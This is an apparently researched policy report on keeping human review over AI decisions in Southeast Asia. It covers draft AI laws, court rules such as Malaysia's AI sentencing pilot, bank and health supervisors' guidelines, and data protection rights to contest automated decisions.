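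The retailer should record who has final authority over rejections and who built, adapted and configured the software. This record would provide the chain of responsibility that Malaysia proposes and help the parties divide the cost of joint liability in Thailand. The retailer should also keep logs for at least six months, Thailand's minimum, within the limits data protection law sets on keeping personal data.

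Other decisions can wait because the drafts do not yet settle how quickly a system must stop when a person intervenes, what training a reviewer needs, or whether human approval will reduce the requirements for a system, as it does in Vietnam. Thailand's draft would also let a committee require AI services of national importance to process data within the country. A company that moved its servers to Bangkok now might do so unnecessarily, since the rule might never apply to it.

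### Waiting, or acting under existing law

Early compliance work can be wasted, because Malaysia's bill has already been delayed and Thailand may leave its high-risk list to decrees that have not been written yet. In Vietnam, duties took effect before the portal for meeting them had opened. Before the law took effect, according to Kashyap, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Kashyap also notes that the EU deferred deadlines because its technical standards were not ready.

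Pachara Naripthaphan argues that Thailand should set a framework but need not rush into strict legislation, and can use existing law for immediate problems, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026). Liu's comparison gives this some support, finding that a dedicated AI act is not a reliable measure of a country's capacity to govern AI. But Liu's model is Singapore, which has extensive general and sector laws and technically capable regulators. The same approach would probably work less well in the Philippines, where mandates overlap.

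Kashyap accepts that governments may grant more time but wants deployers to act anyway. A delay postpones only the duties specific to AI, and banks and hospitals must still comply with consumer protection law, data protection law and the terms of their licences. He wants deployers to get the supplier's account of where a model fails and to run their own tests on local customers and languages, because a model that performs well in English may still misread a Thai medical note.

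Existing law is weaker on human control itself. In January, a Malaysian deputy minister said existing laws would deal with any negative effects of AI (Malay Mail, 2026). An expert in The Star's *Evolving AI could outpace regulation, warn experts* (2026) was less confident, pointing out that Malaysia's data protection law does not clearly address whether an AI system can unfairly deny someone a loan. In the same article, the lawyer Thulasy Suppiah asked that people affected by AI have access to human review and redress. Existing law therefore gives deployers good reason to start preparing now, but it does not remove the need for new legislation.

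The supplier contract is the most urgent item because it may still be in force after the new laws are settled. A five-year contract signed in December 2026 would run until December 2031, more than three years past the latest date that Rajah & Tann Asia expect for Thailand's act. Kashyap recommends clauses on advance notice of model updates, deadlines for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspections and a right to suspend use. The deployer should also add a clause that obliges the supplier to make any changes a new law requires and states who pays for them.

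## Keeping the decision with the official or judge

A supply contract can set who pays to change a system, but it cannot transfer a power that the law gives to a particular person. If a statute lets a welfare officer refuse a benefit or a magistrate send someone to prison, that officer or magistrate has final authority over the case, no matter how much of the work was done by software.

Singapore and Malaysia inherited two rules from English administrative law that keep decisions with the responsible official. The rule against unlawful delegation bars officials from handing their powers to someone else without legal permission. The rule against acting under dictation bars them from using those powers on another person's orders. A licensing officer breaks the second rule if he refuses a permit only because a colleague in another department told him to, even if he signs the refusal himself.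 Courts developed both rules for human advisers, but an officer who signs whatever software recommends is in much the same position.

### Article 27 of Vietnam's AI statute

Vietnam's AI law has a similar rule for state management and public services. Under the second clause of Article 27, AI systems "shall not replace the authority and decision-making responsibility of decision-makers", in VGP's translation. The first clause requires openness, transparency and compliance with the national ethical framework.

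The English versions of the same clause differ on what officials must do with the output. VGP's version makes decision-makers responsible for reviewing and using the results. The Official Gazette translation in Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence* has them "review and use the results", which, read literally, would oblige an official to use an output she thinks is wrong. This is very unlikely to be the intention, since the sentence before it keeps the authority with her. The sensible reading is that she must review the output, may reject it, and is responsible for her choice.

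The third clause requires the agency to prepare an impact assessment report if its system is high-risk or has a significant impact on human rights, social equality or public interests. The report identifies the risks and control measures, and has to ensure that people can oversee the system and intervene. The second condition matters because many systems leave the Prime Minister's high-risk list once a person checks their output. A benefits office that takes its software off the list this way would probably still have to prepare a report, since losing a benefit can be serious for a poor household. Article 27 does not define "significant", so the agency makes the first judgement.

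Under the fourth clause, the agency is responsible for the report's truthfulness and completeness and must publish it, apart from state secrets, business secrets and personal data. A supplier may well call its scoring method a business secret. The agency's oversight of the software is harder to classify as one, so that part of the report should normally be public.

The report describes the system as a whole. Article 27 does not require officials to record why they accepted a particular recommendation, and an agency could publish a thorough report while its staff approve every output without reading it.

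The fifth clause leaves the details to the government. According to Digital Policy Alert, Decree 142 establishes transparency rights and rights for people affected when the state uses AI in administration. The statute defines an affected person as including anyone whose property, reputation or access to services an AI system affects, even indirectly. It requires providers of high-risk systems to give affected people a general description of how the system works and warnings about its risks, but not the source code or detailed algorithms. A general description would not explain to a rejected applicant why the software recommended refusal in her case, so the official has to give her that explanation.

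Under Vietnam's older law on complaints, a first complaint against an administrative decision normally goes to the person who issued it, which gives agencies another reason to identify that official. If the official merely accepted the software's output, the file may go unread until someone complains.

### Sign-off in other civil services

In the Philippines, the technology department and the Civil Service Commission issued a joint circular on AI in government agencies on 9 June 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026) describes it as principles-based, with requirements on governance, accountability and data protection. Agencies should also ensure that outside suppliers meet the same standards. Because the circular is principles-based, each agency will probably still have to specify in writing which official must sign off on an AI output before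 it becomes a decision.

In Singapore, the central AI workgroup consents to a product as a whole, and the officer listed for an agent in GovTech's register may not be the person with the legal power to grant a licence or refuse a permit. An agency that uses an agent for such work should record both names.

### Court rules in the Philippines and Singapore

On 18 February 2026, the Philippine Supreme Court adopted a framework on what it calls "human-centered augmented intelligence". Manila Bulletin's *Supreme Court adopts AI governance framework for the Judiciary* (2026) reports that it covers everyone from the justices to lower court employees, as well as court users and vendors. A circular of 11 March put the framework into operation.

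AI output may not be the "sole, primary, or determinative basis" of any ruling, and the judge must form the legal reasoning and conclusions independently. *Leading Innovation from the Bench* (Batapa-Sigue, 2026) describes supporting rules that require a person to review and approve every output and bar judges, court staff and lawyers from escaping responsibility by blaming the tool. Nobody in the judiciary may use a tool until the full court has authorised it, and the court decides the permitted extent of its use case by case.

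The framework also creates a record by requiring disclosure. Olegario writes in *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence* that users must disclose at least which tool and version they used, why and how much they used it, and how closely a person controlled it. They must also confirm that they have kept the output in case someone later asks to examine it, state that they followed the framework's principles, and accept final responsibility for the result. Vietnam's Article 27 has no comparable list for individual decisions.

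Courts may use AI for transcription, translation, legal research, proofreading and summaries, among other tasks, according to Daily Tribune's *May AI decide a court case* (2026). Summaries are the hardest of these to reconcile with independent reasoning. Suppose a judge reads a four-page summary of a 300-page record, and the summary omits that a witness later withdrew her statement. The judge may reason independently but start from the wrong facts. Human review helps only if someone checks the summary against the record, which takes much of the time the summary saved.

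Singapore's main court guidance on generative AI, the *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users*, took effect in October 2024. It covers people who file documents and does not regulate how judges reach decisions. Lawyers, prosecutors and people who represent themselves may use AI to draft court documents, but not to generate evidence. They are fully responsible for what they file, and have to disclose their use of AI only if the court asks. A judge may therefore read an AI-assisted submission without knowing it, and depends on whoever filed it to have checked it.

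### A drug sentence in Sabah

Malaysia has gone further than either country by letting software recommend sentences. Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm, developed the software with the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. The software compares a new case with those courts' decisions from 2014 to 2019.

Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun first used the tool in Kota Kinabalu in February 2020. One of the two defendants that day was Denis P. Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, charged with possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The offence carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to RM100,000, or both.

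His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected. He argued that the court should consider only the material before it and feared that the software might affect the court's thinking, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) adds that the defence relied on Articles 5(1) and 8(1) of the constitution, which protect personal liberty and equality before the law. The magistrate replied that the tool would only assist her, and continued.

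The software recommended ten months in prison, with a probability of 54.31 per cent. The court read this out to Modili and explained the system before accepting his guilty plea a second time. The magistrate then sentenced him to 12 months, partly because of the very high rate of drug cases in the area. Modili appealed, and the High Court cut the sentence to six months without giving a reason or ruling on the constitutional objection.

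Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that the judge followed the recommendation in the case Hamid appealed. However, the newspaper report of the hearing and Daud's account both put Modili's sentence at 12 months. Reuters may have confused Modili with Hamid's other client that day, Christopher Divingson Moinol, whose sentence matched the recommendation.

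The magistrate did not copy the software's answer in Modili's case, but the tool may still have affected the outcome in two ways. First, Modili confirmed his plea after hearing "ten months" and then received 12. The chief judge of the two states had mentioned that defendants could change their plea after seeing the recommendation, presumably as a protection for them, but this also lets the software influence a defendant before the magistrate has decided anything. Second, if courts in Sabah had already been passing heavier sentences because drug cases were common there, the ten months reflected that, and the magistrate may have counted it twice by adding two more months for the same reason.

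The percentage is also easy to misread. The software's workings were so unclear that Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise what its components and the "recommended percentage" might be. Daud's description suggests that the tool gives one percentage for a fine and another for prison, and recommends whichever is higher. If so, the 54.31 per cent was the probability of prison, compared with about 46 per cent for a fine, and did not measure whether the term should be ten months or six. A magistrate who took it as support for the length of the sentence would have misread it.

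### How closely judges follow the tool

Malaysia's chief registrar extended the tool to lower courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam in July 2021, for 20 common offences. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes two later cases. The table lists them alongside those from the first day.

| Defendant | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | Result of appeal |
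|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modili (2020) | 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Moinol (2020) | 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | No appeal reported |
| Adrian Kheung (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | No appeal reported |
| Sukerdi (2025) | 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. A broader analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of cases, according to Reuters. In other cases, judges reduced the recommended sentence because of mitigating factors or raised it as a stronger deterrent. This is fairly good evidence that judges did not simply obey the software during the pilot. It does not rule out a weaker influence, because a judge who would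 have imposed six months may impose nine after seeing a recommendation of ten.

The pilot's results may not hold elsewhere, either. Judges using a new tool under public attention have reason to be careful, and magistrates in Kuala Lumpur receive recommendations based on sentences from Borneo, where local conditions may differ. Hamid told Reuters that the AI "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its answer without question. He is a defence lawyer who opposed the tool from its first day, but his concern is plausible. The Oxford Institute found no mandatory AI training for Malaysian courts and no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings as of July 2026. The judicial codes of ethics require independence and diligence in general terms.

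The argument for following the tool more often is that sentences would be more consistent. Abang Iskandar, who later became chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said that judges had given different sentences for similar offences, according to Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help of AI*. A magistrate who departs from the recommendation merely to prove her independence would bring that problem back. Abang Iskandar also stressed that the recommendation is not binding, because the tool may not account for what is unique about a case.

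The tool's inputs support that caution, because two cases with identical inputs can still deserve different sentences. The published lists of inputs include age, employment, marital status, nationality and past acquittals, but not whether the defendant has children to support. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) points out that in rape cases the tool accepts only "yes" or "no" on whether the victim suffered psychological distress.

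Using the software to save time makes such differences harder to notice. Abang Iskandar said that reading the past cases lawyers submit takes at least an hour, while the software needs a few minutes. A judge would also use those cases to check whether the software's recommendation is reasonable. If a court adopts the software to avoid reading them, its judges lose part of their basis for disagreeing with the recommendation.

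### Records that would show judgement

An official who follows every AI recommendation still has the legal power to decide, and her signature is usually enough to make the decision look valid. An agency or court can keep records that help to show whether she actually used any judgement.

Requiring written reasons is an obvious first step. In Sukerdi's case, the High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. A court can verify this only if the magistrate explains the decision. "The software recommended ten months" is not a reason, and a fluent paragraph is not enough either, because a language model can write one in seconds. Reasons are more convincing when they discuss something the tool did not take into account, such as Modili's seven children, and explain why it did or did not change the result.

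How often an official departs from the software's recommendations is informative mainly when the official makes many decisions. Suppose a benefits officer decides 600 applications a month, the software is wrong in 5 per cent of them, and a careful officer would notice half of the errors. She would be expected to depart from the recommendation about 15 times a month, and the chance that she never does so is about one in four million. A magistrate who uses a similar tool for 20 sentences a year, with the same care, would have a 60 per cent chance of never departing from it. A year of full agreement would therefore be alarming in the benefits office, but it would be very weak evidence of a problem in the magistrate's court. Nobody should turn the expected number into a quota, since an officer could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

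Logged time can show that an officer did not review a file, but it cannot prove that she did. If the log shows 40 seconds on a 20-page file, the officer did not read it, but 16 minutes could mean that she read it or that she was doing something else. The agency should also compare the workload with the hours available. At 16 minutes each, 600 applications take 160 hours, roughly a full month's work, so an officer with other duties cannot spend that long on each one.

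The most direct evidence is a provisional decision that the official makes before seeing the output. In Moinol's case in Sabah, according to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*, the magistrate heard the defence ask for a good behaviour bond and the prosecution ask for prison before she opened the software. She could have written down a provisional sentence at that point. If she had written "six months" and then imposed the recommended nine, she would have had to explain the other three. The match with the recommendation would have been much less troubling if she had already written "nine months".

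A benefits office would lose most of the time the software saves if it did this for every application, but it could do it for 30 randomly chosen applications a month, which would take about eight hours. Judges may object that their provisional views are part of confidential deliberation. A court could respond by sealing the notes and publishing only how often, and how far, final sentences moved towards the recommendation.

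## Satisfying bank and health supervisors

The authority that licenses a bank or hospital can examine thousands of decisions together without waiting for a complaint, whereas an appeal court examines a magistrate's use of software one sentencing decision at a time. ASEAN's Guide is voluntary, and a shop that ignores it may never have to explain why, but a bank has to be ready to show its supervisor how it meets published expectations on AI, or why another arrangement works as well.

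### What Singapore's 2024 review found

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed how selected banks managed AI model risk. Model risk is the danger that a model produces wrong results or that staff misuse sound ones. MAS published its observations that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024).

The good practices MAS observed included extending existing risk policies to AI and setting up forums in which several departments oversee AI together, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024). Banks also identified where they used AI, kept inventories and rated each use by its importance to the bank and its customers. Independent validators reviewed riskier models before launch, while colleagues of the developers could review the less risky ones.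 Banks mostly used generative AI to assist staff, so its output went to an employee rather than directly to a customer.

MAS chose both the banks and the practices it publicised, so the review is better evidence of what a well-resourced bank can do than of what most banks do. It also gives little idea of how often human reviewers catch a model's mistakes. MAS nevertheless stressed that the practices should apply to other financial institutions (K&L Gates, *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so an insurer outside the review would have been unwise to ignore it.

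### The guidelines of October 2026

MAS consulted on formal guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that they take effect on 7 October 2027 and that institutions may implement them in two phases.

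According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first phase covers oversight and risk management systems. The second phase, due by 7 October 2028, covers life cycle controls and staff capability. The consultation draft placed human oversight of individual systems among the life cycle controls. If the final text keeps that arrangement, a bank could have a board-approved policy on human review in 2027 and another year to make the review work in each system. A bank that already lets software refuse loans should not use the extra year, because its customers bear the risk until the review works.

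MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risk and to make clear who is accountable for it. This includes setting the bank's risk appetite (how much risk it will accept) and the policies that keep it within that limit. A board could, for example, decide that no model may refuse a mortgage unless a credit officer has reviewed the file. Senior managers would then have to find officers to do the reviews and report whether they take place.

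The draft also proposed a dedicated committee for institutions with material AI risk. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, objected that most institutions already have suitable risk committees. It wanted boards to set the overall direction and leave the details to management, and it asked MAS to accept global or regional committees in place of local ones.

ASIFMA's members would have to pay for new committees, but their first objection is reasonable, since an existing committee can do the work if it has the expertise and authority. A regional committee is riskier if only its members can switch a system off. If staff in Singapore find a fault at 3 p.m. in January, it is 2 a.m. in New York. A bank that relies on an overseas committee should give someone in Singapore the power to stop the system before consulting the committee.

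CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial institutions remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party develops or operates it. ASIFMA had asked MAS to concentrate on AI that institutions buy directly, because so many suppliers now use AI. A bank can reasonably spend less effort on a caterer's scheduling software than on a credit bureau's scoring model, but it needs enough information from its suppliers to tell such cases apart.

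### How the degree of oversight is set

Vietnam's credit entry depends largely on whether an officer approves the loan, whereas MAS's draft started from the risk of each use. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) describes three factors in the risk rating: the AI's impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings face stricter controls.

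Suppose a bank uses one model to summarise customers' letters for staff and another to reject credit card applications. The summarising model may be far more complex, but a clerk can check a summary against the letter. The card model may be a simple formula, but it has more impact because it denies people credit, and the bank relies on it heavily if nobody reads the applications.

ASIFMA argues that complexity is a poor basis for rating risk, and this example partly supports that view, but complexity still matters for choosing the reviewer. A credit officer checking a formula with eight inputs can notice that somebody entered an annual income as a monthly one, but may have no way to find such an error in a model with thousands of inputs. Impact and reliance are better guides to whether a person must review the output, while complexity is a better guide to what training and tools that person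 needs.

The draft also addressed the quality of the review. Lexplosion Solutions notes that human oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after many decisions in a row. It also notes that institutions should document interventions. A bank could limit how many files an officer reviews in one sitting and record each time an officer changes the result. An inspector can check both measures, though neither guarantees careful work.

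MAS published a toolkit in March 2026 to help with implementation. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed it, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), and it covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents. The expectations for agents are still incomplete, and Tan reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

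### When a model fails

The power to switch off a failing model is of limited use unless the bank has another way to do the work. In Singapore, MAS's binding notice on technology risk management requires a bank to be able to restore each critical system within four hours and limits unscheduled downtime to four hours in any twelve months. The bank must also tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious malfunction. If payments cannot run without an AI model, switching it off stops them, and the outage may count towards the downtime limit. A manager who knows this may hesitate to switch off a faulty model, but a tested fallback removes much of the reason to hesitate.

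Falling back to manual work when a model fails takes planning. At a hypothetical bank, a fraud model sends 20 analysts 1,500 suspicious payments a day, and each takes five minutes to check. When the model fails, the bank returns to an older set of rules that flags 6,000 payments a day. Checking them all would take 500 hours, but the analysts have only 160 hours in an eight-hour day, enough for 1,920 payments. The bank has to decide beforehand whether to hold the other 4,080, release the smaller ones or borrow staff from another department. It should rehearse the choice at least once, because staff who have relied on the model for years may no longer know the older rules.

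### Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) published its guide to AI governance for banks in April 2025. Like MAS, OJK expects human oversight throughout a system's life. The guide is soft law, but commercial banks must also follow OJK's 2022 regulation on information technology. Under that regulation, OJK can issue warnings, bar new products, freeze particular activities and lower the governance score in a bank's health rating. OJK may therefore find that a bank with no one overseeing its credit model has weak technology governance, even though the bank has broken no separate rule on AI.

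The Bank of Thailand issued AI risk management guidelines for financial service providers in September 2025. The guidelines tie the degree of human involvement to risk, which gives Thai banks more specific guidance on oversight than the draft AI act does.

Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, published a discussion paper on AI in August 2025, but its existing policy on technology risk already applies to banks' AI systems. That policy marks binding paragraphs with an S and guidance with a G. MAS separates the two by document, issuing binding notices and non-binding guidelines. A "should" in a Singapore guideline has roughly the same force as a G paragraph in Malaysia, while an S paragraph is closer to a Singapore notice. A regional bank should therefore record the legal status of each oversight requirement beside the requirement itself.

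### Developer, hospital and clinician

Singapore regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device under the Health Products Act. The Health Sciences Authority (HSA) sorts devices into classes A to D by risk and requires registration for classes B to D. In its software guidance, HSA asks developers of AI devices to explain how staff will use the output, and when and how much a person intervenes. HSA thus assesses the human role, and a hospital that removes it may be using the device outside its approved purpose.

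Singapore's health ministry, HSA and the public health system's technology agency issued guidelines on AI in healthcare in 2021. The guidelines address developers and "implementers", chiefly hospitals and clinics. Developers are responsible for sound design and testing and for explaining the device's limits. Implementers decide whether the device suits their patients, train staff and monitor its performance in use. The guidelines are voluntary, but hospitals need a licence under the Healthcare Services Act and must appoint a clinical governance officer, so the ministry has a named person to question. Clinicians remain professionally responsible for the care they give, whatever the software recommends.

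Suppose the hospital using the chest-pain software finds the false alarms tiresome and changes the alert threshold, so that the software flags 600 patients a year instead of 974 but misses 20 heart attacks instead of ten. If the developer tested only the original setting, the hospital is mainly responsible for the ten extra misses. If the developer offered the new setting without warning of its effect, the developer bears much of the responsibility. Either way, the doctor who discharges a patient has to examine that patient properly, but cannot be expected to detect from one patient that the miss rate has doubled.

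Malaysia divides the work in a similar way. Its Medical Device Act 2012 also uses classes A to D, but a registered conformity assessment body, usually a private firm, reviews most devices before the Medical Device Authority registers them, whereas in Singapore HSA evaluates the product itself. Private hospitals in Malaysia need a licence under a 1998 act and must have a "person in charge", much like Singapore's clinical governance officer. Government hospitals are outside that licensing system, so the health ministry has to supervise their use of AI through its own chain of command. In both countries, a medical council can discipline doctors.

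One objection to this division is that it gives clinicians the most visible responsibility and the least control over the software. A doctor who sees 40 patients in a shift did not choose the threshold or the staffing. It is still sensible for a clinician to make the decision, because someone has to examine the patient, but a hospital that blames the doctor for every missed case will not find faults in its own arrangements.

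### From guidance to sanction

MAS's guidelines are not law, and an institution that departs from them does not commit an offence or face a civil penalty for that alone. They still have practical force because MAS states that how closely an institution follows them may affect its overall risk assessment of that institution.

MAS can inspect a bank's files and interview its staff. If inspectors find that officers approve loans without reading them, MAS can tell the bank to correct the problem by a certain date. A bank that fails to do so may receive a worse risk rating and closer supervision. MAS can then restrict its business or require more capital. If the failure also breaches a statute or binding notice, the bank may also face penalties.

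DBS, Singapore's largest bank, went through much of this process over technology failures that had nothing to do with AI oversight. After an outage in November 2021, MAS required it to hold about S$930 million in additional capital. MAS raised the total to about S$1.6 billion in May 2023 after further disruptions. That November it barred DBS for six months from acquiring new businesses, making non-essential technology changes and cutting its branch and cash machine networks. Unlike a fine, the extra capital stayed with DBS, but the bank could not use it as freely.

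This is good evidence that a supervisor can impose serious consequences without first winning a penalty case. But the process can be slow, as the restrictions on DBS's activities came two years after the first outage. Outages are easy to see, whereas a loan officer's careless approvals may go unnoticed until an inspector samples the files. Supervisors and banks also have more reason to notice bad loans than wrongful refusals.

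Health authorities have a comparable range of powers. Singapore's health ministry can inspect a hospital and suspend its licence or attach conditions to it, and HSA can act against the device. A hospital may therefore lose the use of the software even if its staff followed every instruction.

### Records an inspector could ask for

A bank or hospital should be able to produce these records for any important AI system:

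- The inventory entry, with the system's purpose, supplier, current version, risk rating and the name of the person who can stop it.
- The decision that set the degree of human involvement, with the reasons and the board policy or clinical rule behind it.
- The test results from before launch, including results on the institution's own customers or patients, and the approval of any later change in settings.
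- A log of human reviews that shows the time spent, the changes made and the reasons, together with each reviewer's workload and training.
- The date and result of the last rehearsal of switching the system off and working without it.
- Incident reports, the supplier's replies and evidence that someone corrected the fault.
- For a medical device, its registration and approved purpose, so that the inspector can compare them with how the ward actually uses it.

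## Giving affected people access to a human reviewer

Customers whose loan applications are rejected usually cannot demand the bank's review logs, as an inspector can, and they may not know that software was involved. Their power over the decision comes mainly from data protection law, which covers credit and hiring software because it processes personal data. The general data protection laws of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam differ widely on whether applicants can have a person decide again.

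### Indonesia and the Philippines

Article 10 of Indonesia's Law 27 of 2022 lets people object to a decision that is based only on automated processing and has legal or other significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which uses personal data to predict, for example, someone's reliability or performance at work. The law leaves the procedure for objecting to a government regulation (DPR, 2022), which President Prabowo Subianto did not sign until 16 July 2026.

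Indonesia's Government Regulation 33 of 2026 takes effect in mid-January 2027, according to PPC Land's *Data controllers face 2% revenue fines under Indonesia's new data rules*. Organisations must have a mechanism for answering objections and give adequate information about the technology and its consequences. Once an organisation has verified and accepted an objection, it must offer an alternative that involves a person or does not rely on automated processing. The official explanation lists refusals of credit and employment as significant effects, so a rejected applicant will not have to argue that the refusal was significant.

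According to PPC Land, an organisation may refuse an objection only if the decision has no legal or significant effect and the system is very accurate and has safeguards. This is puzzling, because people can object only to decisions that do have such effects. If this description is right, an organisation can't refuse a valid objection merely because its software is accurate.

In the Philippines, the Data Privacy Act of 2012 entitles people to information about automated processes that will be the sole basis of a significant decision. The National Privacy Commission's *Guidelines on the Application of Republic Act No. 10173* (2024) also require an organisation to be able to explain which factors and inputs its AI system considers and how the system affects people. Where automated decisions pose a significant risk to people's rights and freedoms, the organisation must let them contest the result.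 It must also provide for "meaningful human intervention carried out by persons with the necessary competence and authority".

The Philippine guidelines do not limit these safeguards to decisions made solely by machine. Their weakness is that they are an advisory interpreting the 2012 act, so an organisation could argue that the act itself contains no express right to a human decision. That argument would be risky, because the commission wants any doubt about the advisory resolved with the affected person's interests in mind.

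### Malaysia's missing right

Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010, amended in 2024, has no specific provisions on automated decisions. In a 2025 consultation on a guideline, the data protection department proposed rights to refuse a fully automated decision, to know about it and to ask for human review, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2025).

The commissioner issued the final guideline on 30 April 2026. The detailed summary in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* lists no right to human review, and neither does Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDP Commissioner launches Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The commissioner seems to have dropped the right after the consultation.

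The rest is advice to organisations, which should tell people about automated decisions, the reasons for them and their possible consequences. Those that use AI should not make it the sole basis of a decision, and should appoint trained reviewers with the authority to evaluate its output. The Star's *JPDP rolls out new guidelines to strengthen data protection, including AI use* (2026) quotes the commissioner as saying at the launch that the guideline "ensures that we retain human elements". The guideline may encourage organisations to keep humans involved, but Hogan Lovells' *Malaysia issues three data protection risk management guides* (2026) describes all three new guidelines as not legally binding, though they show what the regulator expects.

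### Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam

Singapore's act gives people no right to object to an automated decision or to have a person make it again. PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision* (2024) are not binding and concentrate on consent and information. For high-impact decisions, companies "may wish to consider" publishing how people oversee the system. PDPC also accepts that companies may sometimes use personal data without consent to develop AI, such as software that assigns jobs to platform workers or makes a first selection of job candidates.

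An applicant in Singapore can learn how a bank assesses people in general without learning what it concluded about him. HSBC rejected a man's credit card application in 2018. When he asked for the internal report on it, the bank sent him a copy with parts blacked out (PDPC, 2021). PDPC held that a bank may withhold the opinions behind such an assessment, according to CNPLaw's *Examining the Exceptions to the Access Obligation* (2021). In its 2024 guidelines, PDPC cites HSBC as a bank that met its duties by explaining how it used personal data and AI in credit assessments.

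Thailand's 2019 data protection act has no special rule on automated decisions. It lets people object to the use of their data in certain cases, depending partly on the organisation's legal ground for using it. Vietnam's Law on Personal Data Protection, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a general right to object to processing but does not list a separate right to a human decision. Vietnam's AI law requires that people be able to intervene in a system's decisions, but it does not expressly let a rejected applicant demand such intervention.

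| Country | Will the person learn of the automated decision? | Can they object? | Can they demand an explanation? | Can they obtain a new decision by a human? | Only if the decision was solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Yes, at least on objecting | Yes | Of the technology and consequences | An alternative to the automated decision, usually with a person | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes, if the risk is significant | Of the factors and inputs | Human intervention, under the advisory | No |
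| Malaysia | Yes, under the guideline | Only by withdrawing consent | General reasons, in the notice | No express right | No; minimal human involvement also counts |
| Singapore | Not always | Only by withdrawing consent, where the use depends on it | General policies; opinions may stay secret | No | No special right |
| Thailand | No specific duty | In certain cases, to the use of data | No specific right | No | No special right |
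| Vietnam | No specific right in the data law | Generally, to the use of data | No specific right in the data law | No express right | No special right |

Malaysia's act does not apply to the federal and state governments, and Singapore's does not apply to public agencies. Someone refused a public benefit in either country has to rely on administrative law.

### When a signature removes the right to object

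The retailer that screens 3,000 job applications a month rejects 2,400 of them. A recruiter who spent five seconds clicking "confirm" on each rejection would need three hours and 20 minutes a month. The retailer could then argue that a person made every decision, so Indonesia's right to object does not apply. In Vietnam, an officer's approval can take credit software off the high-risk list. In both countries, an applicant can be worse off when a person signs without checking than when nobody signs.

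A good answer to the retailer's argument is that Article 10 concerns the basis for the decision, and a recruiter who never opened the file added nothing to it. European data protection authorities read similar wording this way in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), treating a decision as solely automated if the person involved routinely applied the machine's result without any real influence on it. The regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone (ADGM) warns in *Data Subject Rights* that a decision may also count as solely automated because of automation bias or because the reviewer cannot interpret the output. Neither document binds an Indonesian authority, but the reasoning fits the Indonesian text.

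It is harder for the applicant to prove that the decision was solely automated, because she cannot see how long the recruiter spent on her file. She can ask who reviewed it and what that person examined, but the retailer controls the logs. An Indonesian regulator could help by presuming that a decision was solely automated unless the organisation can show what its reviewer did.

If a recruiter carefully reads only a shortlist of the 600 applicants whom the software ranked highest, the software alone rejected the other 2,400. Whether a person took part in a decision should therefore be judged separately for each applicant's file.

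Without a limit such as "solely", a company might have to repeat every decision in which software played a small part, including those a person had already considered properly. The Philippine advisory bases its limit on the risk to the person affected, which is a better test because having someone sign off on the decision does not change that risk. Malaysia's broader definition also covers decisions with minimal human involvement, such as when someone only enters the data. A recruiter who only clicks "confirm" is arguably no more involved than that, but Malaysia attaches no right to human review to this definition.

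### A rejected applicant in three countries

Suppose a job applicant left work for two years to care for her mother. In February 2027, a retailer's software rejects her because it treats career breaks as a sign of unsuitability, and no recruiter reads her application. HHQ's *Automated Decision-Making and Profiling under the PDPA* uses this flawed treatment of career breaks to illustrate the danger of such systems.

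In the Philippines, she can ask which factors the software considered, and the retailer must be able to tell her that career breaks were among them. She can also contest the result and ask for someone competent to review it. Because the advisory gives no examples of a "significant risk" to her rights, the retailer might reply that losing one shop job isn't one. That reply would be weak, particularly if the retailer uses the software for all its vacancies and she would fail each time.

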